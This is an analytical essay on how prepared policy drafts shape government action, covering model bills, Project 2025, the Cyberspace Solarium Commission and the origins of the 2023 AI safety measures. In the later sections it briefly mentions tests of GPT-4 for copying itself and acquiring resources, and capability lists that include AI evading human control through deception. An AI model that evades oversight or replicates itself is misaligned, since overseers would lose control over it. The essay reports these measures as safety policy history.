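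Even a perfect count would measure only agreement between the plan and later policy, not the plan's influence. Several people who wrote the plan later ran the agencies they had written about, and might have done the same things without it. Many of the proposals were also old Republican aims. In its 1981 list of education proposals, Heritage asked Reagan to abolish the Department of Education and recorded the result as "Proposed", according to Education Week's *Excerpts from the Heritage 'Report Card'* (1981). Congress never agreed, and 45 years later WYSU (2026), a public radio station, listed dismantling the department among the policies under way.

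The similarity of the totals is another reason for caution. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025) observes that carrying out about half of Project 2025 seems in line with the first year of Trump's first term. Although Reagan embraced Heritage's book and Trump disowned it, loose counts suggest that both had carried out around half to two-thirds of the proposals after a year. Similar totals would be likely if the percentage mostly measured how far a Republican administration agrees with a conservative think tank. A test of influence would need to look at proposals the administration was unlikely to have thought of itself.

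The Heritage Foundation may influence staffing more than it influences policy aims. By its own count, about 70 of its former employees worked on Trump's first transition or in his first administration. New officials who have read the same plan and know which office can carry out each part don't need to spend their first months finding out. Presidents already lose many of those months because the Senate takes so long to confirm appointees.

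### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress can also ask for a ready-made text. In 2018 it set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose a strategy for defending the United States against serious cyberattacks. The 14 commissioners included four members of Congress from both parties, senior officials from the agencies that would have to carry out the strategy, and outside experts. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, co-chaired the commission.

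The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Its staff also drafted more than 50 legislative proposals, so members of Congress could immediately offer recommendations they liked as amendments. Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and some of the commissioners sat on the committees that write it. The bill that became law on 1 January 2021 contained about 25 of the recommendations. It created a National Cyber Director in the White House and let the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, search other agencies' networks for intruders without asking their permission.

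On 13 December 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. Russian intelligence had used the code to enter several federal departments. People who favour preparing for crises like to point out that the commission had published its proposals nine months before the hack became public, as gabsherm does in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post about influencing AI policy after a crisis.

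But both chambers had already passed the defence bill, the House on 8 December and the Senate on 11 December. Trump then vetoed it for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him. SolarWinds may have made a few members more willing to override, but it cannot explain why the provisions were in the bill. The commission succeeded mainly by preparing for a scheduled window, the annual defence bill.

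The SolarWinds hack had more effect on a later law. A private security firm, itself a victim, had discovered the hack and reported it voluntarily, and Congress began asking why no general law had required it to. The commission had already recommended a reporting law. Congress left one out of the next defence bill, in December 2021, then passed it in March 2022 as part of a spending act. The law requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. By the time it passed, criminals had also shut down a major fuel pipeline, and Russia had just invaded Ukraine. Having the recommendation ready did not produce a quick law after SolarWinds, and it is hard to say which of these events persuaded Congress.

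The commission's former staff kept working as a non-profit project, CSC 2.0, which publishes a yearly assessment. According to Edwards, in *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*, they judged that the government had fully implemented 30.5 per cent of the recommendations by 2022. Their figure for 2024 was 48 per cent, but the most recent assessment, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma 2025), puts it at about 35 per cent, with another 34 per cent nearing implementation and 17 per cent on track. The blog post's claim that the government implemented roughly 80 per cent can be right only if it counts unfinished work.

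HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls, Solarium Commission Reports on Unprecedented Setbacks* (2025) reports that nearly a quarter of the recommendations CSC 2.0 had counted as complete lost that status in 2025. Congress had not repealed the main laws, but an office can keep its legal basis and still lose the staff and budget it needs. The likely causes can be inferred from the project's suggested remedies, which include restoring money to CISA and the State Department, bringing back an advisory council that let companies and agencies share plans, and giving the National Cyber Director more authority.

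### Comparing the three routes

| | Model bill | Transition playbook | Commission draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months in one state, years across the country | Hours for an order, months for a regulation | Months, if a yearly bill is due |
| Democratic scrutiny | Hearings and a vote, but members may not know who wrote the bill | No vote before an order takes effect | Published proposals, but little debate on each clause of a huge bill |
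| Dependence on one party | High for ideological bills, low for technical ones | Almost complete | Low |
| Durability | Until the legislature repeals it | Until the next president revokes it | The law lasts, but funding may not |

Transition playbooks are the fastest to put into effect because an executive order needs only one person's agreement. For the same reason, the next president can cancel the order quickly, as Biden did with Schedule F. The effects of closing an agency or programme are harder to undo. A later president could quickly revoke the orders that dismantled the US Agency for International Development, but would need years to rehire its staff and rebuild its programmes.

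Model bills are slower, but their sponsors can keep trying. In 2011 Arizona used text based partly on model bills to create a small voucher scheme, which let parents of disabled children spend public money on private schooling. Legislators later extended it to all pupils, but voters rejected the extension in 2018 by 65 per cent to 35. The legislature passed another universal scheme in 2022. It is fair for supporters to call this persistence and for opponents to say that the legislature ignored a clear vote.

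A commission is the best choice for a proposal that has to outlast a change of government, because members of both parties will have endorsed it. But a commission only works if its members can agree, which was easier on cyber defence than it would be on school vouchers or abortion. Congress also has to ask for one, so an outside group may wait years for a commission on its subject, whereas it can write a model bill at any time.

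### Does ready-made law hide its authors?

Critics of model bills object that companies are writing the laws that voters elected legislators to write. Lisa Graves, who investigates corporate lobbying, told the 2019 reporters that their work showed how much of the democratic process "has been outsourced to special interests". Defenders usually reply that legislatures have always depended on outside drafting. "This is how all laws are written," said Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a group that campaigns for gun control. Some of the copied bills made it easier for soldiers to vote or increased penalties for human trafficking.

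Her reply is more convincing about drafting than about secrecy. A part-time legislator cannot be an expert on asbestos trusts, school finance and data security, and a bill by someone who knows the subject may well be better. But a group can write a bill and put its name on it. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, has drafted model state laws openly since 1892, and nearly every state has adopted its commercial code.

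Legislators can end up supporting bills they might not support if they knew who wrote them. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator in the country, though he was the main sponsor of only one. When reporters showed him the list, he said he would reconsider his support for two that came from ALEC. One limited a company's liability for asbestos, and Murt said he would never support limiting victims' right to sue. Of the more than 50 sponsors the reporters interviewed, half knew they had sponsored a model bill. Another 20 said they did not know where the text came from or claimed to have written at least part of it.

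The Center for Public Integrity's *If corporations write a bill, should lawmakers have to tell you?* reports that some critics want a rule requiring sponsors to disclose who wrote a bill. A group could evade the rule by having a friendly legislator retype its draft, and members might reject a sound bill because they dislike its author. Still, the rule would have required Murt's colleagues to add only one line to a memo. Giving legislators more staff would address the shortage of time and expertise that Hertel-Fernandez describes, but it would cost much more, and voters rarely reward politicians for it.

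## When preparation is worth its cost, and how to tell whether it mattered

Governments probably never use most policy drafts written for a future crisis or election. A think tank with money for one more researcher has to guess whether another draft is worth the salary. If the government later adopts something similar, the think tank also has to guess whether its draft influenced the decision.

### A simple model of what a draft is worth

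The formula below illustrates how to split the first guess into parts. It is not a finding from the research on policy windows, and nobody has measured the numbers in the example.

net value = q · f · (a1 − a0) · d · B − C − r · L

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a window opens before the proposal goes stale | 0.5 |
| f | Chance that the proposal fits that window | 0.3 |
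| a1 − a0 | Chance of adoption with preparation, minus the chance without it | 0.1 |
| d | Share of the benefit that lasts | 0.5 |
| B | Benefit if the government adopts the proposal and keeps it | 1,000 |
| C | Cost of preparing it | 2 |
| r · L | Chance that the work backfires, times the loss if it does | 2 |

B, C and L are in the same unit, say millions of dollars. If a window has a 13 per cent chance of opening each year, the chance that at least one opens within five years is about 50 per cent, so q is about 0.5. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 7.5. Subtracting 2 for the work and 2 for the risk of backfire leaves 3.5, so the draft is worth writing.

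The proposal is worth writing even though it has only a 1.5 per cent chance of changing what the government adopts. A group could be right to write dozens of such proposals in a row without changing any policy, and its funders would struggle to tell it apart from a group that was wasting their money.

The answer depends heavily on whether the policy lasts. If d is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected benefit falls to 1.5 and the net value to −2.5. In this example, the draft breaks even when about 27 per cent of the benefit lasts. The first Schedule F order, which President Biden revoked after three months, would have fallen far short of that threshold. Finding a sponsor in the other party may therefore be worth as much as improving the odds of adoption.

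The easiest term to forget is a0, the chance that the government would have adopted the policy anyway. It is often high in a severe crisis, because governments want to act and many people suggest the obvious measures. The 1938 drug safety rule and the 2008 purchase of bank shares are likely examples. Preparation adds more when the measure is useful but not obvious.

The formula is too imprecise to settle whether a funder should pay for a particular draft. If each of the five terms in the expected benefit could be half or double the figure in the table, the result could range from about 0.2 to 240. The formula is more useful for comparing two drafts on the same subject, since many of the errors will affect both.

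### Several drafts instead of one

Nobody knows what the next policy window will look like, so it helps to have more than one proposal. If each of five proposals independently has a 30 per cent chance of fitting the window, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

But four more drafts also cost money. Suppose the government will adopt at most one draft, and each costs 2 to write and carries an expected loss of 2 from backfire. Writing two drafts then gives the highest net value, 4.75, while writing five gives only about 0.8. If the later drafts reuse the research and contacts behind the first, so that each extra draft costs 1 in total, including the risk of backfire, five drafts are worth about 12.8 and become the better choice. This favours cheap variations on one piece of research over five separate projects.

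Variations that take little effort to write are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all five drafts share an assumption that makes them useless, and that otherwise each has a 60 per cent chance of fitting. Each draft still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one fits is 49 per cent, compared with 83 per cent if the drafts were independent. Nearly all of Britain's pandemic planning, for example, shared the assumption that nobody could stop the virus.

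Drafts are more independent if they would fail for different reasons. For example, a bill for Congress, a bill for a state and an order an agency could issue under existing law each need approval from different people. Rewriting the same bill five times for different disasters helps less, because one hostile committee chair could block all five versions.

### Acting now or saving for later

The formula compares writing a draft with doing nothing, but a donor could also invest the money and spend a larger sum later. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, have debated this choice. Some favour an urgent strategy of spending soon because they expect decisive events within a few decades, while others favour a patient strategy because they expect better opportunities later, possibly long after their own deaths.

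MacAskill (2020), *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, makes the philosophical case for patience. He uses a model from Trammell (2020), *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, and calls a time more influential the more expected good a unit of resources does when spent directly at that time. Money earning a real return of 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it today makes sense only if today is unusually influential. MacAskill doubts that we are among the most influential people who will ever live.

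His main reason is that, if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber us, so it would be an enormous coincidence if we were among the most influential. He thinks the informal arguments about AI are too weak to establish something so unlikely. He also expects people to keep learning. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it.

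Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. MacAskill accepts that fast economic and technological change is a strong reason to think the present is unusual. He adds that fast change also makes long-term plans unreliable, which is a reason to doubt that a policy draft will still be usable in ten years.

One of his examples applies closely to policy. If a donor has a 60 per cent chance of making the right choice and a successor would have an 80 per cent chance, the donor should pass the money on, even at some cost. Someone who does not yet know which AI rule would help has the same reason to wait. But the successor may not get the same choice, because the window may have closed or a government may have adopted a worse rule that is hard to change.

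Philip Trammell, the economist whose model MacAskill uses, argued in an interview that research counts as an investment only if it returns more than the money would have earned in the market (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…*). If a donor will need an answer in 100 years and the research takes 20, it is better to invest the money and start the research in year 80 with a much larger budget.

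Trammell's interviewers raised the problem of work that has to happen in order, as when builders must finish one floor before starting the next. He agreed that such work must begin before the decisive moment, although he thought diminishing returns to spending in any one year already captured much of the point. Kingdon's softening up is work of this kind, because even a donor with a hundred times the budget cannot compress the five years a committee spends getting used to an idea into one month.

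Trammell also accepted that if AI will soon transform society, donors have a "very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". He did not think COVID-19 was such an opportunity, because most of the damage would come within a few years, so governments and less patient donors were already willing to pay. On this reasoning, a patient donor should ignore many of the policy windows that attract the most attention, unless the decisions made in them will have unusually lasting effects.

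Policy research falls somewhere between patient and urgent longtermism. *Patient vs urgent longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most longtermist "spending" is really investment, because it pays for research, careers and communities that should produce more people and influence later. Preparing for one anticipated risk, such as a pandemic, partly does this too, by increasing the number of people who take global problems seriously, but much of its value disappears if the risk never materialises. Reforms to voting systems or political debate are at the patient end, since they might take decades to produce benefits.

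By that standard, a bill written for one type of AI accident is mostly spending rather than investment, because it loses value each year as the technology and the surrounding law change. The drafters' skills and government contacts last longer, at least while the drafters stay in their jobs. The people who wrote the Treasury's April 2008 memo stayed, but many of the Trump aides who had rehearsed for a pandemic did not. A patient donor should therefore prefer to pay for staff who can draft quickly on several subjects, while an urgent donor has more reason to pay for the draft itself.

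Patient and urgent donors also affect each other. *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models two funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they discount the future. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything early on and the patient funder pays for everything later. The impatient funder also benefits from moving first, because they can spend heavily at the start and rely on the patient funder to cover later years. Patient donors could reasonably leave work on this year's AI legislation to urgent donors. But the model concerns when to spend money, and money saved for later may not be able to buy familiarity with a proposal.

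By August 2026 people were having the same argument about a much shorter period. MacAskill thought philanthropists should save money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disagreed, and a commenter there quoted another critic's argument that money would do much less good by then, because humanity would either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of funding.

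A model that Cook describes allows for some of both strategies. It tracks the AI safety community's money, research and influence separately, and includes a "fire alarm" after which funders spend whatever they have left. Cook says that Trammell found a flaw in how the model handles that final period, so its results deserve little weight, but treating influence separately from money seems right. EA Funds, a grantmaker, similarly argues that large grants to established organisations are possible only because somebody made small grants to them earlier. It was launching a fund for this kind of work in 2026, so it had an interest in the answer.

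For policy work, this suggests funding people and relationships early and keeping some money for the policy window, when a group may need lawyers and extra staff for several weeks.

### Four tests of influence

After a government has adopted something, people who had proposed it tend to claim credit. Four questions help to check the claim:

1. Did the text exist before the window opened?
2. Did the people who made the decision have it?
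3. Does the outcome resemble it more than it resembles rival proposals?
4. Was the outcome unlikely without it?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, that is strong evidence that the text had little direct effect, but three yeses show only that it could have had one. The table applies the questions to cases from earlier sections, and most of the answers in the last column are disputable judgements.

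| Preparation and outcome | Text came first? | Deciders had it? | Closest match? | Unlikely without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early drafts of the 1938 Act; proof that new drugs are safe | No | | | |
| Kefauver's bill; proof that drugs work, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Treasury memo; purchase of bank shares, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably not |
| US pandemic playbook; early response in 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | |
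| Solarium Commission; National Cyber Director, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Project 2025; return of Schedule F, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The third question is too easy for a document that proposes many things. The Treasury memo had four options, and Project 2025's book had hundreds of proposals, so some resemblance to later policy was almost certain. Matches in arbitrary details are better evidence. Two groups may independently propose that companies report cyberattacks, but they are less likely to choose the same unusual definition of an attack.

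The fourth question is the hardest, because nobody can observe what the government would have done otherwise. It helps to know what officials were planning before they saw the text, and what similar governments did without it. Trump, for example, had signed almost the same Schedule F order in 2020, before Project 2025 existed. A group can also write down, before any window opens, what it expects the government to do if left alone, and give the prediction to an outsider. This takes almost no effort and makes it harder to decide afterwards that the outcome had always been unlikely.

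The tests miss some real influence. If softening up works as Kingdon described, a proposal may be combined with others over years, and the official who drafts the law may not remember where the idea came from. The tests would then miss the first author's contribution. They work better for claims about a particular text than for claims about a school of thought, such as Friedman's case for free markets.

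### What is scarce: ideas, positions or political will

People who agree that preparation matters still disagree about what is missing. Some think there are too few worked-out ideas, and would fund research and drafting. Others think good proposals exist but the people who wrote them lack trusted positions near decision-makers. A third group thinks political will is lacking, meaning too few decision-makers want to act and will accept the political damage. In the formula, more ideas mainly raise f, better positions raise a1 − a0, and stronger political will mainly raises q.

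The case for preparing ideas is strongest where a government wanted to act but had nothing suitable. In March 2020, British ministers were willing to close most of the economy but had no lockdown plan. After 11 September 2001, civil liberties groups had principles to offer but no legal text. By contrast, the oil spill bill was in Congress for 14 years, and more drafting would not have resolved the dispute over state liability laws.

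gabsherm takes the view that positions are scarce, and writes of AI policy that "The proposals exist. The positioning is what is missing." The post points to more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI as a sign of how far ahead industry is. Its historical examples are the bank rescue, the PATRIOT Act and the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, and it concedes that all three came from relationships inside government. They are good evidence that insiders have an advantage, but weak evidence that an advocacy group could gain the same advantage by getting to know congressional staff. ALEC's long relationships with state legislators are a better precedent, although most of those legislators already agreed with its aims.

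Plans prepared inside government can also be ignored or delayed. The White House did not follow its own National Security Council's pandemic playbook, and the Treasury economists' mortgage subsidy had to wait for a new president.

Those two cases fit the view that political will is scarce. So do the Senate's failure to pass the 2009 cap-and-trade bill and its 2013 vote on background checks. People who hold this view also point out that research rewards new ideas, while politicians are more likely to act when several people they trust independently tell them the same thing. On this view, funders are wrong to refuse to support a second group because the first already covers the subject.

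But it is easy to blame any failure on a lack of political will, or on a closed window, after the fact. The first explanation is useful only with separate evidence of will, such as polls, recorded votes or what politicians were prepared to give up. By that standard, the Senate lacked the will to extend background checks. British ministers had the will when they took up "prevention", at least at first, but they still had few specific measures to adopt.

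None of the three views fits every case, perhaps because the terms in the formula multiply. An excellent draft is worth nothing if q is zero, and a group gains little from a wide-open window if its proposals do not fit it. In the example, q can at most double, while a1 − a0 starts at 0.1 and can grow far more. That favours work on positions, if the numbers are roughly right and building contacts does not take too much time or money. A group with a good draft and no contacts can also give the draft to an organisation that has them, though the group will then have less say over which parts survive.

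## Where the AI measures adopted in 2023 came from

Showing that preparation shaped the AI measures of 2023 requires a text written before the surge of interest in AI. Before ChatGPT came out, researchers had spent several years writing about government testing of AI and about regulating computing power, but hardly anyone had written rules that a government could adopt. Most of the detailed drafts date from between March and October 2023, after the policy window had opened.

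### From ChatGPT to the EU agreement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, with a report on safety tests that includes outside testing |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT |
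| 4 May | Vice President Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks senators for a licensing agency |
| 22 May | OpenAI's leaders suggest an international agency like the one for nuclear energy |
| 7 June | Britain says it will host a summit on AI safety |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act, with duties for foundation models |
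| 21 July | Seven companies accept the White House's voluntary commitments |
| 19 September | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November | Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |
| 8 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| 18 December | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |

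Of the three governments, only the European Union had a bill in progress when the surge began: the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The US and UK governments had none, and every measure they adopted that year was one that a president, a minister or a company could take without a vote in the legislature.

### What people had written before ChatGPT

The clearest early proposal came in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (August 2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who had recently co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no regular supply of information about it.

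They wanted governments to repeatedly measure what AI systems could do. An agency might test commercial face recognition for racial bias, follow scores on standard research benchmarks, or track who controlled the chips, data and skilled people needed to develop AI. Governments could contract out some of the work, but they should set the objectives and keep the core data and tools themselves. In the paper, they suggested starting with small pilot projects. They predicted that without such measurement, new products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

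Whittlestone and Clark's paper was a well-argued options memo, but it had no legal text or budget and left open which body in each country should do the work. They said they were asking only for what an ordinary customer could find out, not for privileged access to companies' internal information. Governments later ignored that limit, and the American order of 2023 required companies to report their training plans and test results privately.

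Work on computing power had gone a little further. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, which made it an obvious thing to measure. In a 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors asked AI developers to try measuring and reporting the computing power used in a project. On 7 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT was released, the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, using technical limits on what a chip or a supercomputer could do. So officials had already written a rule based on computing power, though it applied to hardware and was made under export law.

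The most finished American documents on AI dealt with other problems. In October 2022 the White House science office published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, with principles on discrimination, privacy and the right to a human alternative. In April 2023 the Center for American Progress (2023) urged Biden to issue an immediate executive order putting it into effect. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. These subjects take up a lot of the 2023 executive order. Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* lists the order's requirements in eight tables, and only the first covers safety and security. But finished text did not fully decide the order's content, because its only new legal duties for AI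 developers concerned the most powerful models, for which nobody had a finished text in January 2023.

There is good evidence that the safety proposals were unfinished. On 17 April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, listed measures he thought would reduce the risk of catastrophe, including licences for frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, outside safety testing and an emergency off switch for large data centres. To his knowledge, none of the ideas had enough detail "to allow for immediate implementation", though experts had begun drafting details for most of them. He was well placed to know whether a finished bill existed, because he worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this research, and sat on Anthropic's board.

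### Reporting above 10^26 operations

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing the most powerful models, or intending to, had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), how they protected the weights, and how the model did in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

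The order left the exact technical conditions to the Commerce Department and set temporary ones until the department defined its own:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- a cluster in a single data centre, linked by fast networking, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

Someone with technical knowledge probably chose the first and third figures as a pair, since a cluster just large enough to report could train a reportable model in a reasonable time. Running at 10^20 operations a second, it would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs get perhaps 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum, so the job would take about a month.

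The number 10^26 had appeared in public by July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, reporting to give regulators a view of AI development, and a way to make companies comply. An appendix discussed how a law might define the models it covered. One simple option was a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, which the authors estimated would cost around $100 million or more. They liked that such a rule is objective, that a developer can apply it before training begins, and that anyone who can afford so much computation can also afford to comply.

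They also saw problems with a fixed threshold. Better algorithms would let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so the threshold would gradually miss dangerous models. A developer could also release a model just below the threshold for someone else to train further. The authors said they had no definite recommendation and left open which agency should regulate.

The matching number is weak evidence that the order's drafters used this paper. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and anyone who wanted a round figure higher than that of any existing model would probably have chosen 10^26.

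The wording is better evidence. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of sufficiently dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive personalised disinformation, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, its term for the models it covered, lists all of these except disinformation, in the same sequence. Its last item is evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups working separately would be unlikely to both choose that phrase. The match does not show who wrote it first, because the paper's 24 authors and the White House's advisers may both have been using an earlier draft.

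One of those advisers was the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long-standing government contracts. Its president told a Senate subcommittee in April 2023 that he had earlier worked in the White House on national security and technology (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to him in September 2024 to demand an account of RAND's role. The letter cites a *Politico* report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, but a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

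Cruz wanted to discredit the order, and some of the claims in his letter are strained. He argued that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). That testimony dates from 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. RAND's staff were probably advising on the order by then, so the overlap may show only that they gave Congress and the White House the same advice. Still, both sides accept that RAND gave the White House recommendations, which is more direct evidence of influence than exists for any of the published papers.

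The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industrial supplies for national defence. The order doesn't say which part of the Act it relies on, but the law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) points to a section that lets the president collect information for studies of the country's industrial base. The government had long used that power to survey manufacturers. Demanding continuing reports on a new technology was a bolder use of it, though still a way of collecting information.

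The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a second reporting duty, which would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This duty extended an earlier plan. In 2015, President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump used that emergency to order rules on identifying foreign cloud customers. The 2023 order relied on the same emergency and added AI training to the plan.

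The measure probably took the form it did because of the legal authority available. Muehlhauser had wanted licences for large clusters and for frontier models, compulsory security standards, and compulsory testing with an independent auditor. The order replaced all four with reporting requirements. A company had to disclose its cluster, model, security measures and test results, but it did not need permission to train, and the section set no minimum standard for security or safety. An information-gathering law could support these requirements, but anything stronger would probably have needed legislation from Congress. In October, knowing which statute could support part of the proposal was more useful than another paper arguing for all of it.

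### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The idea of testing models for specific dangerous abilities partly predated the surge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, began work on such tests in 2022, and before GPT-4's release in March 2023 it examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the full argument and described how test results should affect a developer's decisions.

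The paper pairs dangerous-capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model would tend to use its abilities harmfully. It focuses on extreme harm, meaning something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It recommends that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued harmful aims of its own.

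Testing should start before a large training run, on smaller models that may give early warning, and continue at intervals during training. If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the run, change the training method or train a weaker model. Before release, the company's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors should all be able to test the model. Testing should continue after release, because users find abilities that the developer missed. The paper acknowledged that there were too few auditors to do this properly.

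Many of the authors worked at the companies that would have to run the tests, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Clark and Whittlestone, who wrote the 2021 proposal, were also authors.

Two months later the White House published its voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test new models before release, protect model weights, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The promises about testing and security applied mainly to models more powerful than those already on the market. The commitments had no statutory basis, although the Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers.

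The July commitments listed what testers should look for: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with cyberattacks; the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems; the ability to copy itself; and social harms such as bias. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the October order required companies to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication. These match the first four subjects on the July list, in the same sequence, so the order's drafters almost certainly worked from that list. Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication are also among the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues had set out in May. Congress was already familiar with the concern about biological weapons, which Matheny (2023) had raised there on 8 March.

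Within just over three months, the White House had turned the companies' promises into duties to report. This softening up could happen so quickly because the companies had already accepted the substance. They would have found it awkward to object to reporting the results of tests they had publicly promised to run.

Company policies followed the May paper more closely than government policy did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September, defined AI Safety Levels modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model had reached a higher level, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards, and it promised to pause training if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used a similar structure, scoring models in four risk categories and barring the release of any that still scored "high" after safeguards.

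Anthropic thanked ARC's testing team for its help with the policy, and people from both organisations had worked on the May paper. Few other cases from 2023 have such clear evidence of influence. This influence was also much easier to achieve, because the people with the idea could take it directly to the people who had to approve it, and nobody had to find a legal authority or a majority.

### The British taskforce and the Bletchley Declaration

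Britain's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. When the government announced the taskforce in April 2023, it said the taskforce would help Britain build and use its own foundation models safely, in public services and across the economy. The government compared the plan to the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which put outside experts in charge of a large budget and let them report directly to the prime minister.

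In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce. Two months earlier he had written a long newspaper essay warning about the race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce concentrated on the risks of the most advanced models and hired researchers to test them. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November it became the AI Safety Institute. The institute needed no new law, because ministers could create it with money they already controlled and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily.

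The institute looks a lot like what Whittlestone and Clark recommended, especially in having technical staff inside government who set their own questions. But I find no sign in the public announcements that ministers were carrying out that proposal, and the Vaccine Taskforce explains the institute's structure better. The 2021 paper may have mattered less because it offered a plan than because its readers already agreed with it when they were offered jobs.

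The Bletchley Declaration came from the summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced in June. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that they would work together to understand the risks. The declaration created no legal duties. Nobody had drafted a text like it in January 2023, though in 2019 dozens of governments had endorsed general AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

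The declaration's vocabulary shows some influence from the researchers. It is mainly about "frontier AI", the term that both the May and July papers used. Anderljung and colleagues explain that they avoided "general-purpose AI" because EU legislation already used it in another sense. The governments adopted the researchers' term but changed what it covered, roughly as Kingdon would have expected. The July paper excluded narrow systems, such as a model that designs toxic molecules, on the grounds that more specific laws should cover them, while the declaration included narrow systems that could cause similar harm.

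### The EU's lower threshold

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI according to its use, so a system for sorting job applications counted as high-risk. The draft had no separate rules for models that could be used for almost anything. Member states added some in the version they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, so they must have been working on the problem beforehand. The Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for all foundation models, but neither version had a compute threshold.

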